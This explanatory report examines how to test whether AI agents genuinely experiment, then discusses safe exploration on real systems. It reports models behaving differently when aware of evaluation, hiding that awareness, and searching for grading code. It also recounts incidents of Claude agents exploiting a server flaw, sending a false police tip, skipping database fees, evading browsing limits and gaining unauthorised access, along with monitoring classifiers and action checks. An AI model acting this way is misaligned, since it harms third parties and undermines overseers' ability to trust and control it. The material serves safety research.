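In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments that changed how aware models were of being tested. Models did more covert harm when researchers reduced this awareness and less when they increased it, so awareness can itself change behaviour.

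Researchers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, although this finding comes from the institute's pre-release testing of models, not from causal puzzles. A better control is to hide the same causal problem in ordinary work and see whether the agent tests it in the same way.

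Hobbhahn reports that some models also search for the grading code, looking for files with names like "grader.py". An agent that can read the rule in the program's code doesn't need to experiment, so researchers have to keep the code out of reach, as Cloos and colleagues did in their main runs.

### Which studies used which controls

| Control | GX-Chen and colleagues | Samiei and colleagues | Alderete and colleagues | Jhaveri and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Cloos and colleagues |
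|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names or setting | No | "Nexioms" | No | New number rules | Random names | New island |
| Comparison | Random and ideal programs | Adults | Model without added structure | Same models, other instructions | Simple programs | Agents without experience |
| Limit or price | 32 moves | Players chose when to stop | 50 or 75 moves | 45 tests | Price per sample | One hour per task |
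| Swapped or supplied evidence | Yes | People only | No | No | One model | No |
| Different rules | OR and AND | OR and AND | Rule changes during the game | OR, AND and "exactly one" | Linear and curved effects | No |
| Transfer | New objects, in one experiment | No | No | From numbers to blickets | No | New tasks on the same island |
| Altered feedback | No | People only | No | No | No | No |
| Edited memory | No | No | No | No | No | Three agents |

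Each study leaves at least one shortcut open. The game of GX-Chen and colleagues always has two blickets, so a model that remembers this could use the fixed routine. Samiei and colleagues used their strongest controls only with people, and their four-object game is small enough for a short list of tests to cover. Alderete and colleagues named the rules and wrote a monitor for the change they were about to make. Jhaveri and colleagues allowed so many guesses that a lucky one could count as a discovery.

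Liu and colleagues rule out memory and easy exhaustive search most firmly. However, an agent can solve their problems from observations alone, so a right answer doesn't show that it experimented. Cloos and colleagues can show that the agents' notes mattered, but they have no comparison group of agents with less to find out.

Because of these gaps, a score alone can't show whether an agent experimented or used a shortcut, so researchers have to look at how the agent got the score. The gaps don't show that any model used these shortcuts. GPT-5's record, for instance, does not look like a fixed list.

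### A stricter blicket test

A better test could combine these controls in one game. It would have eight objects with random names and a device that isn't in the model's training data. Two or three of the objects would affect the device, under a rule that isn't given in the instructions. The rule could be "any", "all" or "exactly one" of those objects, or "at least two" if there are three.

There are 28 possible pairs and 56 possible triples, which give (28 × 3) + (56 × 4) = 308 explanations. Eight on-or-off results can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 explanations, so guaranteeing the right answer takes at least nine tests. The agent could test any combination, with a penalty for each test, and would give one final answer. A random guess from the full list would be right one time in 308.

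Before testing any model, the researchers would run four programs on the game. One would choose tests at random, one would work through the combinations in order, and one would plan each test from the results so far. The fourth would use the best fixed list of tests that a computer search could find and then reason perfectly from the results. The researchers would limit the number of tests so that the planner usually succeeds and the fixed list usually fails. An agent would have to beat the fixed list to show that it chooses tests in response to results.

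The main experiment would then have five parts:

1. **Split the game.** After a few tests, the researchers copy the conversation and choose a combination whose result is still uncertain. Half the copies see the light come on and half see it stay off, and the game continues with a rule that fits. The next test should be informative in both cases. Since models can vary their choices at random, each half needs many copies.
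2. **Remove the uncertainty.** Other copies receive evidence that leaves only one explanation. They should stop testing, as the children in the bead study mostly did when they had little to learn.
3. **Swap the players.** As a yoked control, another group reads the tests and results of matched players.
4. **Ask for predictions.** The agent states the rule in its own words and predicts eight untried combinations on which the closest rival rules disagree. Guessing would get all eight right one time in 256. The agent then meets new objects, sometimes under the same rule and sometimes under a different one.
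5. **Edit the notes.** The researchers delete the rule from some agents' notes and replace it with a false one in others. If an agent uses its notes, its predictions should change, and further tests should let it discover the false rule.

The first part is possible only with machines. A researcher can return a language model to the same moment and show it a different result as often as needed, which a psychologist can't do with a child.

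A final version would frame the same problem as ordinary work. Eight settings in a program would replace the objects, and a crash would replace the light. The agent would have to finish a job that the crash interrupts, with no instruction to experiment. If it tests the settings as carefully as it tested the objects, its skill is not limited to obvious puzzles.

Researchers need about 80 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%. Samiei and colleagues ran 24 per rule. Researchers would also need to generate a new machine for each game, because games that repeat a few machines give less information than the same number of games on different machines.

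## Can a system trained on human text experiment, or only imitate experimenting?

Language models are trained on many descriptions of experiments, so an agent that passes even a strict blicket test might only be imitating experiments described in its training data. Some psychologists think such systems can pass on discoveries but not make them. Other researchers reply that a system can learn a strategy for experimenting from written records, then use it to discover things the records do not contain.

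### Passing on and finding out

In 2023, the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that language models pass on what people have already found out, while children discover new causes by acting on the world. Training makes a language model better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes, but a child who expects a lever to raise a toy duck can press the lever and see whether the duck appears.

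Yiu and colleagues tested this idea with tools. In one problem, the player has to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that can be used to draw a circle. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was about as good as people at picking the associated object (83.3% against 84.9%). At picking the object that would work, adults scored 95.7%, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%.

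Gjerde and colleagues point out that GPT-4 trailed the children by less than the children trailed the adults, yet nobody concluded that children cannot innovate. They gave 100 British adults and two models a harder version of the task, with 20 new problems and four objects in each. When prompted to assess each object separately, GPT-4o got 85% right, less than one percentage point below the adults, who had no such instruction. Without that instruction, the model scored 12 to 14 points below them. The gap in 2023 is therefore better evidence about those models and prompts than about learning from text.

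Neither version shows whether a model can experiment, because the player picks from a list and never tries the teapot. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how agents discover tools, notes that children who are shown how to use a tool can do so years before they can invent an equivalent one. Choosing a substitute from a list falls somewhere between using a demonstrated tool and inventing one.

Kosoy and colleagues used blicket detectors to test causal reasoning. In 2022, they found that trained agents failed on unfamiliar machines and that GPT-3 and PaLM made elementary mistakes. In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) gave Google's LaMDA text versions of twelve classic experiments and scored its answers from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning it did as well as a child. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding but only 1.34 on causal reasoning, with scores between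 0.44 and 1.12 on the blicket tasks. In one answer, it identified the blicket as a bright blue wig. The researchers suggest that language conveys much of our social knowledge, while causal learning may require exploring the physical world.

LaMDA read the evidence but chose no tests, so its scores show that it was bad at drawing conclusions from text. Newer language models are much better at this than the models behind the 2023 argument, which all date from that year or earlier. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came close to a perfect score when it read the ideal tester's records, without handling an object.

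Gopnik has not changed her mind as models have improved. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview recorded in October 2025, she compares AI to print and libraries, which also give people access to what others know. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that reasoning models can prove theorems. She replied that they reproduce patterns of reasoning from text, and that she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. AI proved new mathematical results in 2026, but this does not show that it can experiment, because a proof follows from axioms and finding one does not require testing how an unknown system responds.

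Some agents on the simulated island came closer to meeting Gopnik's standard when they ran tests and found a rule about throwing that the researchers did not know was there, even if the agents had first read about the idea.

### Learning to experiment from records

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could become a scientist by reading about other people's experiments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that a system that only fits patterns in data learns which things occur together but cannot reason about what an action would cause.

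Lampinen and colleagues reply that it depends on what the data contain. Records of experiments include what someone changed and what happened next, and this is still true when somebody else reads them. Their argument has four steps:

1. The records show an expert setting each variable in turn, seeing what changes, and then using the results to reach a goal.
2. A learner copies the first part on a new system. This is easy, because the expert always does the same thing.
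3. The new system responds in its own way, so the learner now has results that were not in any record.
4. The learner uses these results to choose the action that best serves its goal.

A learner could fail at the last step. Suppose changing variable D had no effect on variable E in any of the records. On the new system, setting D to 4 raises E by 6, and no other variable raises it by more than 2. A learner that has picked up the general strategy will use D to raise E, while one that has memorised which variables mattered in the records will not.

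The researchers tested this with a neural network and five variables, A to E, whose connections changed in every game. The network had five moves to explore before it was told which variable to maximise. It had learned only by copying a program that played well, without making any moves of its own during training. D never affected E in the training games, even indirectly, but was the main influence on E in the test games.

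The network still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever move had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. So it had learned how to use results, not just which variables had mattered before.

The network explored by a fixed routine, though, setting every variable once whatever it saw. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to test only those, even when the records contained no experiments on that set. Its tests then depended on the cue, but still not on earlier results. Setting one variable at a time would also miss an AND rule, and Lampinen and colleagues note that their method would need to test combinations of variables when causes interact.

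In another game, the networks came closer to choosing tests based on earlier results. To find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, the player had to change one feature of an object and then pick the object that stood out. The program that the networks copied stopped trying other features once it had found the right one. The networks also succeeded with new combinations of features, and they learned better when they had to predict explanations too, such as that shape was the rewarded feature.

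The researchers gave a text version of this game to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example games in which the right feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the right feature was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers made the task easier by selecting examples that worked well and having the model choose its moves from a short list.

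The argument therefore works only if the records include interventions and their results, and the learner can act when it meets a new system. In the harder tasks, explanations mattered too. Good records also seem to matter. Kosoy and colleagues had trained a simple network to copy other agents' moves on the blicket detector, and it did very poorly because, they explain, the same observation can call for different moves under different rules. Lampinen and colleagues' network could remember the whole game, and it copied a program that always collected enough evidence before acting.

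Lampinen and colleagues show that learning from text does not, in principle, prevent a system from finding new causes. They still expect systems that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies, and the causal systems they studied had only a few variables and no feedback loops. Many current agents have also had training in which they acted and saw results, so "trained on human text" describes only part of their training.

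### Five requirements for curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, set a higher standard. They accept that agents act, see results and change what they do next, but object that the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. They conclude that current agents explore "stochastically", by drawing varied outputs from a fixed function, and not out of curiosity. They draw five requirements from research on artificial curiosity, which one of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber, has worked on since the early 1990s.

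| Requirement | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Score predictions made before each action |
| Update from interaction | Improve its predictions because of what it observes | Compare it with an agent that does not get the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions for what they will reveal | Offer equally useful actions, then remove the internal signal that favours learning |
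| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned beyond the context window | Clear the context but keep the memory, then clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | Set its own question | None |

An agent that meets the first four counts as curious even if a person chose the question. The fifth applies only to open-ended investigation.

Fixed weights do not prevent an agent from learning during a task. A good predictor of a blicket machine calculates

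P(next result | results so far) = Σ P(next result | f) · p(f | results so far)

where the sum runs over the possible explanations f. The formula stays the same, but the probability of each explanation changes with the evidence. In the earlier example with three objects and six explanations, the chance that B alone lights the machine starts at 2 in 6. It rises to 1 in 2 if A alone lights the machine, and falls to 1 in 4 if A does not. The ideal tester of GX-Chen and colleagues is also a fixed program, and nobody would say that it ignores the evidence.

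Amayuelas and colleagues discuss this objection. They accept that learning within the context can meet the first two requirements, with some limitations, and call it a "boundary case". But they say it fails the next two, because the agent does not choose actions for what they will reveal, and it loses its gains when the observations leave the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once). They add that better prompting cannot solve either problem.

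Blicket games cannot settle whether an agent acts out of curiosity, because the task is to find out how the machine works, and the moves that serve the task are usually the ones a curious agent would make anyway. The proposed test avoids this problem by making the actions equally useful for the task, but its second half requires researchers to find and remove the signal behind the agent's preference. Psychologists cannot do this with a child, so children could not pass the full test.

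A model with fixed weights can help to train a curious agent. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, studied how to turn such a model's predictions into a reward for learning. Rewarding surprise is a poor choice, because

expected surprise = expected information gain + randomness that no learning can remove

Each toss of a fair coin gives one bit of surprise, even to someone who knows the coin is fair, so an agent that seeks surprise could keep tossing it forever. The researchers measured how much an observation improves the model's predictions of later results, rather than how surprising it is.

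They proved that when actions change the situation and chance plays a part, no reward based on a finite number of the model's predictions always equals the information gain. If results depend only on the chosen test and the hidden rule, their reward approaches the information gain as the run gets longer. A blicket detector that the player clears after every test meets this condition, but an island where moved blocks stay moved does not. Amayuelas and colleagues take the proof to mean that the method works only when actions leave the environment unchanged. But the proof rules out only an exact measure, and an inexact one could still be a useful guide.

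### Does learning have to last?

The requirement that gains outlast the context window is practical, because an agent that forgets its results will have to repeat its experiments, which would ruin a long research project. But curiosity doesn't require lasting memory. Someone with severe amnesia who takes a clock apart to see how it works is curious, even if they forget the answer by evening.

Whether an agent meets the requirement also depends on how engineers build it. An agent that solves a blicket machine within one long context and keeps no notes fails the requirement, but the same model could run the same tests and pass if it had a shorter context and a notes file. Deleting the island agents' notes, which was close to the test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for this requirement, mostly showed where the agents stored their knowledge.

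Their example of curiosity is less strict than their definition. It describes an agent that studies a new material, updates its hypotheses and carries the update forward to the next experiment. An agent can do this by learning within its context, so that kind of learning should count for a single investigation. Lasting memory matters for building on the result later.

Amayuelas and colleagues answer two other defences of current agents. The first is that agents use tools. They reply that acting on an environment is not the same as improving one's predictions about it, and cite Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents often ignore solutions they come across. That study tested open-weight models from 2025 and did not measure their predictions, so it cannot support a claim about all current agents. The second defence is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. They reply that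 it usually does so between training episodes, too late to help with what the agent has just seen. This is true, but training can also teach a model how to learn within an episode, a complication they acknowledge.

They also say that when the relevant calculation might happen inside a model, researchers should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. Their main claim, that current agents do not explore curiously, goes further than this.

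### Three meanings of "genuine"

The two sides often disagree because they mean different things by "genuine experiment." They may be asking where the agent's strategy came from, whether the strategy responds to new evidence, or whether the agent wants to know the answer.

Behaviour alone cannot show where a strategy came from, because an agent that copied it and one that invented it could run the same tests. Lampinen and colleagues could trace the strategy's origin because they had created the training records. An agent that succeeds on a system unlike any in the records cannot have copied the answer, but it may have copied the method. A copied method can still produce a real experiment, as when a schoolchild learns from a teacher to control variables and then uses this to discover something neither of them knew.

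Researchers can tell whether an agent is experimenting or only imitating experimenting by changing a result and seeing what the agent does next. The answer does not depend on whether the agent learned from text or whether its weights change.

Researchers can measure whether an agent wants to know things if "wanting" means a steady tendency to seek information. They could offer the agent information that is useless for its task, make it give up something small to see that information, and check whether it still looks when its instructions do not mention curiosity. Behaviour cannot settle whether the agent feels a desire to know. People assume that a child who keeps pressing a lever feels something like their own curiosity, partly because children resemble them in so many other ways. That reasoning is much weaker for a language model, and a model's claim to be curious adds little evidence because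 the model learned from text in which people constantly say that they are curious.

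## How can agents experiment on real systems without doing harm?

A child who puts the wrong object on a blicket detector can take it off. The machine goes back to how it was, and the result affects nobody else.

A test on a real system can harm people who have no part in the test. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a clinic's booking program needs a certain setting, so it switches the setting off. If bookings fail, the agent can switch it back on, but some patients will already have given up on getting an appointment. In a blicket game, the same kind of test would be a good move because it changes one thing and gives a clear answer.

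Researchers call this problem safe exploration, which means learning by trying things out while limiting the harm. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues made it one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They were thinking mainly of reinforcement learning, in which an agent sometimes has to take an action that looks worse than its usual one to find out whether it is better. In their example, a cleaning robot may try different ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. They wrote that designers can forbid a few known dangers in advance, but that this gets harder as agents become more independent and their surroundings more complex.

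Language-model agents have read about mops and sockets, so they rarely need to learn such things by accident. But they can act on almost anything with a web address, including systems the agents' designers never thought about.

### What agents have done on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude models took on real websites and online services. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and that it notified every agency involved. The table gives an example of each kind, with some details from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a news summary of the report.

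| What the agent did | What it was working on | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a university's server by exploiting a software flaw | A scientific analysis that needed a tool it could not reach | Finishing the task |
| Sent a false tip through a police form | Inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages | Finishing the task |
| Queried a state agency's database without paying the fee | A researcher's statistics project | Finishing the task |
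| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool | Fetching web pages | Reaching the pages |

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

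Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

None of these cases looks like an experiment. An agent that sent a false tip to find out how the police respond would be running a very bad experiment. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude was only "producing example content for the task", though the company adds that its view of the cases may change. Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop.

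The agent's work on the university server comes closest to an experiment. The agent had to find out how the server worked before it could run anything there, so some of its steps may have been real tests of what the server would do. But it investigated the server only because it couldn't finish its analysis otherwise.

The cases are therefore poor evidence that curiosity makes agents dangerous. They still matter here because an agent that experiments to answer a question would use the same forms and servers it uses for assigned tasks. A false tip wastes a detective's time whatever the agent's reason for sending it, and the same monitoring would have to catch it.

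### When is a test worth its risk?

An agent that always chooses the test with the highest expected information gain ignores what the test might break. A more complete measure subtracts the harm and the cost:

V = b·G − p·L − c

Here G is the expected information gain in bits, b is the value of each bit, p is the chance that the test causes a loss, L is the size of that loss, and c is the resources the test ordinarily uses.

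In an invented example, a bit of information is worth 5 points. An agent can test a change on the live system, which yields 1 bit but has a 2% chance of losing 500 points, or on a copy, which yields 0.8 bits and always loses 1 point.

| | Live system | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.8 bits |
| Worth of the information | 5 | 4 |
| Expected loss | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of the test | 0 | 1 |
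| Net value | −5 | 3 |

An agent that maximises information chooses the live test, which is worse than doing nothing. The live test is worth running only when the chance of the loss is below 1%, and it is better than testing on the copy only when that chance is below 0.4%. If the question starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, testing on the copy leaves an average of 0.2 bits unresolved. Resolving them would be worth 1, but following up with the live test would still carry an expected loss of 10, so the agent should accept the remaining doubt.

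Estimating p is difficult because an agent can't safely measure it by trial. The agent would need about 750 live tests in a row without a loss to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.4%. If the true risk were 2%, that many tests would cause 15 losses on average. The estimate has to come from another source, such as records of past failures or someone who knows the system.

Because it uses averages, the formula also treats a 2% chance of losing 500 as equal to a certain loss of 10, which is wrong if losing 500 would close the clinic. It also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same person, although the agent's user gets the information and a stranger may bear the loss.

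### Playgrounds and copies

The simplest way to make p small is to let the agent experiment where there is little to damage. The simulated island that Cloos and colleagues built is one such place. Each agent was isolated from the internet and the other agents, and an hourly reset put every object back in place. When one agent threw the island's only ring too hard and lost it in the sea, the next reset brought it back.

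What an agent learns in a playground may be false outside it. On the island, for example, a number in the simulator's code sets how much of a thrower's motion a block inherits. An agent that moves to a real system has to run live tests to check which of its lessons still hold, although it may need fewer of them than it would have without the playground.

A playground also protects others only while it is isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models were doing assigned exercises, so these were not experiments in the sense used here either.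 An experimenting agent would face the same danger, because it has little reason to hold back if it believes that nothing around it is real.

The cases were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models had done, and found three. That search did not include a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious. It published this result on 9 September and found the milder case of the police tip 19 days later.

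Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the connection before a run and by never telling an agent that its actions have no consequences. The second measure makes a playground less useful, because an agent that treats it as real will try less in it.

A copy of a real system resembles that system more closely than an invented world does. Software teams routinely try changes on a copy before changing the version customers use. The copy in the example above yields 0.8 bits, which is the yield when a copy answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question wrongly about 3% of the time. At an error rate of 11% it would yield only 0.5 bits, and at about 24% the information would no longer be worth the cost of 1. An agent that doesn't know the error rate will trust the copy too much.

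Copies also have less obvious problems. A copied customer database contains real people's details, and a copied shop may still be able to send real emails. It is often impossible to copy how other people react. An engineer could reproduce the Philadelphia tip form in an afternoon, but the copy wouldn't show how the detectives who read the tips would respond.

### Steps, permissions and limits

When an agent can answer a question only by experimenting on the live system, it can prefer steps that it can undo, such as changing one setting after saving the old value. Undoing a step restores the system but doesn't reverse everything that happened in between. Restoring a database doesn't recover the orders that customers couldn't place while it was down, and deleting a message doesn't undo its effect on someone who has already read it. Whether a step is reversible depends on who has seen or relied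 on its result, which an agent often can't tell from the system alone.

An agent can ask permission from someone who may know more, but this works badly if it asks so often that people approve requests without reading them, or if they can't tell what a proposed test would do. Permission given in advance has gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that before the police tip, Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in or register on a site, give personal details or send anything destructive, but nothing stopped it from filling in and sending a form. A list of allowed actions would have been safer, because anything its writer forgot would have stayed forbidden, but it would also have blocked many harmless actions.

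The person who gives permission must also have the right to give it. An agent's user can permit tests on their own files, but neither the user nor the company that built the agent can permit tests on a stranger's website.

A limit on an agent's experiments can cap the money it spends, the number of tests it runs or the number of people it exposes. This limits the number of accidents more than their size. An agent allowed ten live tests, each with a 2% chance of losing 500, still has an 18% chance of at least one such loss. A better limit would count each test according to the worst harm it could plausibly do. Very tight limits can backfire if an agent skips the controlled comparison to save money and then acts on a false belief.

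Software can also check each action before it happens. Anthropic now runs a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, to watch for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, which is much faster than finding a false tip after ten weeks.

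Anthropic has also built tools that, in tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. The designers already knew those cases, so this is the least the tools should do, and it gives little idea of how they would handle new ones. Harmful actions are harder to identify when agents experiment, because a harmless test of how a system responds can look much like probing it for a weakness. A check strict enough to block every harmful action will therefore also block some useful experiments.

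### Act, experiment or abstain

These checks look for forbidden or suspicious behaviour. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes a check on whether the agent has good reason to think that its action will help, since an action can be permitted and correctly written and still make things worse. Suppose the records show that a service runs faster after a restart. If engineers mostly restart it at night, when few people use it, the evidence is confounded by the low traffic, and the restart itself may do nothing or even slow the service down.

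CIVeX is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It uses past records and a causal map, drawn up in advance, of what affects what. For each action that would change something, it works as follows:

1. It checks whether the map allows the action's effect to be calculated from the records, for instance by comparing nights with nights.
2. If so, it estimates the effect and a cautious lower limit for it. It approves the action if the lower limit is at least zero and the cost is within a set limit, and otherwise rejects it.
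3. If a hidden cause makes the calculation impossible, it calls for an experiment, provided that the action is reversible and cheap enough.
4. If the action fails either condition, the program abstains.

In Rovai's worked example, an agent wants to add an index to a database to speed up searches. After adjusting for how busy the database is, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower limit of 2.85, and approves the action. If the causal map had included a possible hidden cause, CIVeX would have requested an experiment.

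Rovai tested the program on 1,890 simulated decisions about jobs such as restarting services and deleting logs. About half the proposed actions were harmful. In 1,050 cases, any hidden causes were fairly weak. In the other 840, Rovai made the hidden causes strong enough to reverse an action's apparent effect, so harmful actions looked useful in the records and useful ones looked harmful. The figures are shares of all decisions, and the first row shows what a program that knew every true effect would do.

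| Decision made by | Weak hidden causes: harmful / useful actions run | Strong hidden causes: harmful / useful actions run |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0% / 49.7% | 0% / 54.5% |
| CIVeX | 0% / 29.6% | 0% / 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% / 29.6% | 0% / 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% / 28.2% | 1.0% / 28.0% |
| A policy rule that ignores the map | 0% / 49.7% | 28.3% / 6.9% |

CIVeX never approved a harmful action. Opus 4.7, which received the same map and was told to reason step by step, was almost as safe, but with strong hidden causes it ran only about half as many useful actions as CIVeX. With weak hidden causes, CIVeX was too cautious and passed up two fifths of the useful actions, while the simple rule took them all without a mistake.

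The experiments in this test were ideal and could not hurt anyone. When CIVeX requested an experiment, the simulation supplied the results of a randomised trial and removed the hidden cause from the map. A real trial would have meant carrying out an action of unknown effect, and about half of these actions did harm. The score counted only the final decision, so the zero in the table means that CIVeX drew safe conclusions from harmless experiments. When hidden causes were strong, CIVeX also needed these trials to do better than a program that always abstains. When Rovai turned them off, CIVeX's average score fell from 2.23 to 0.99, exactly the score of that program.

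CIVeX also depends on having an accurate map. If the map is right and the statistical assumptions hold, the chance of approving a harmful action is at most 5% per decision. Rovai tested a wrong map by marking some measured causes as hidden, and CIVeX still approved no harmful actions. But that error makes the program more cautious, because it then assumes there are more hidden causes than there are. Leaving a hidden cause off the map is the dangerous error, because CIVeX would then rely on a misleading calculation.

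Zero harmful approvals in 1,890 decisions would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.16% if the decisions were independent. But they came from only seven simulation runs, and Rovai recommends a bound based on the runs. That bound is far looser, because zero failures in seven runs is consistent with failures in up to 43% of runs. On a separate set of partly real data, CIVeX approved harmful actions in 10 of 7,470 cases, or 0.13%.

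CIVeX would not have settled the police tip question either. It checks whether an action improves a chosen measure, but somebody has to choose a measure that includes the people outside the task and specify which actions are reversible.

### A protected childhood

Children face a version of the same problem, and Gopnik has an evolutionary explanation of how they can experiment safely. Any animal has to divide its time between trying new things and using what already works, and one that spends its days exploring will get too little food. Humans have an unusually long childhood, during which adults feed and protect them. Children can therefore explore widely when they have the least to lose, and use what they have learned when they grow up.

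Gopnik compares this to simulated annealing, a search method in which a program starts with large random jumps between possible solutions and gradually makes smaller ones. The early jumps keep it from settling on the first decent answer. Similarly, an agent could explore freely in a playground first and then cautiously in the real world.

The parallel between children and agents is weakest on protection. Adults can focus mostly on protecting a child from the world because a four-year-old is small and slow and has no access to a state agency's database. But people need to protect the world from an agent, because it can be an expert at operating computers while knowing very little about the particular system it is working on, a combination that hardly exists in childhood.

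Children also learn from the damage they do. A child who breaks a sibling's toy sees that it stays broken and that the sibling is upset. An hourly reset removes this kind of evidence, so an agent could learn excellent techniques in its playground without ever experiencing lasting consequences. Designers could leave some damage in place between sessions, or have simulated people depend on the objects, so that carelessness has consequences the agent can observe.

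People can carry childhood habits into adulthood, but an agent may lose its notes, or its developer may replace the underlying model with one that has never been in the playground. However, thousands of agents can share what one of them learned, along with its mistakes.

### Is a better experimenter safer?

A better experimenter needs fewer tests to answer the same question. For the three-object blicket machine described at the start, a learner who plans each test from the earlier results needs 2.67 tests on average, while one who follows the fixed list needs four. If every test carried the same risk, the planner would do a third less harm per machine. It should also end up with fewer false beliefs, and so make fewer harmful mistakes when it acts on what it learned.

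Total harm depends on the number of questions as well as the number of tests per question, so the saving disappears if the planner investigates 50% more machines. Good experimenters will probably be given more to investigate. In TasteVal, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 1/32 as much as an expert's, and people tend to order more experiments when they get that much cheaper.

Running fewer tests can do more harm, even on a single question. Suppose an agent wants to know how much traffic a server can take before it crashes, and the answer is equally likely to be any of 16 levels. The most informative plan is to test the middle level, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. This always takes four tests, but each has an even chance of crashing the server, so the plan causes two crashes on average. An agent that starts at the lowest level and goes up one level at a time needs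 about 8.4 tests on average, but never causes more than one crash.

The two plans differ because a yes-or-no test is most informative when both results are equally likely, which here means a one-in-two chance of a crash. The same conflict between learning quickly and avoiding crashes arises whenever an experimenter is trying to find out what will break a system. A skilled experimenter will choose the first plan if the only goal is to run as few tests as possible, but may choose the second if the goal is also to limit crashes.

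Skill at finding out how a system works also helps an agent get around its restrictions. Among the cases from October 2026, a small model produced the clumsy one, a made-up murder tip, while Anthropic's most capable models of the time produced the more technical ones, such as the university server case. These few cases were chosen for publication, so they can't establish a trend, but they fit the idea that better models make fewer careless mistakes and have more ways to do harm, either on purpose or in pursuit of a task.

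Researchers could measure this by giving agents of different ability the server problem on a simulated network, letting them decide how many questions to pursue, and recording both crashes and answers. Crashes per answer would show whether more skilled agents investigate more safely, and total crashes would show whether they investigate so much more that they still do at least as much harm overall.
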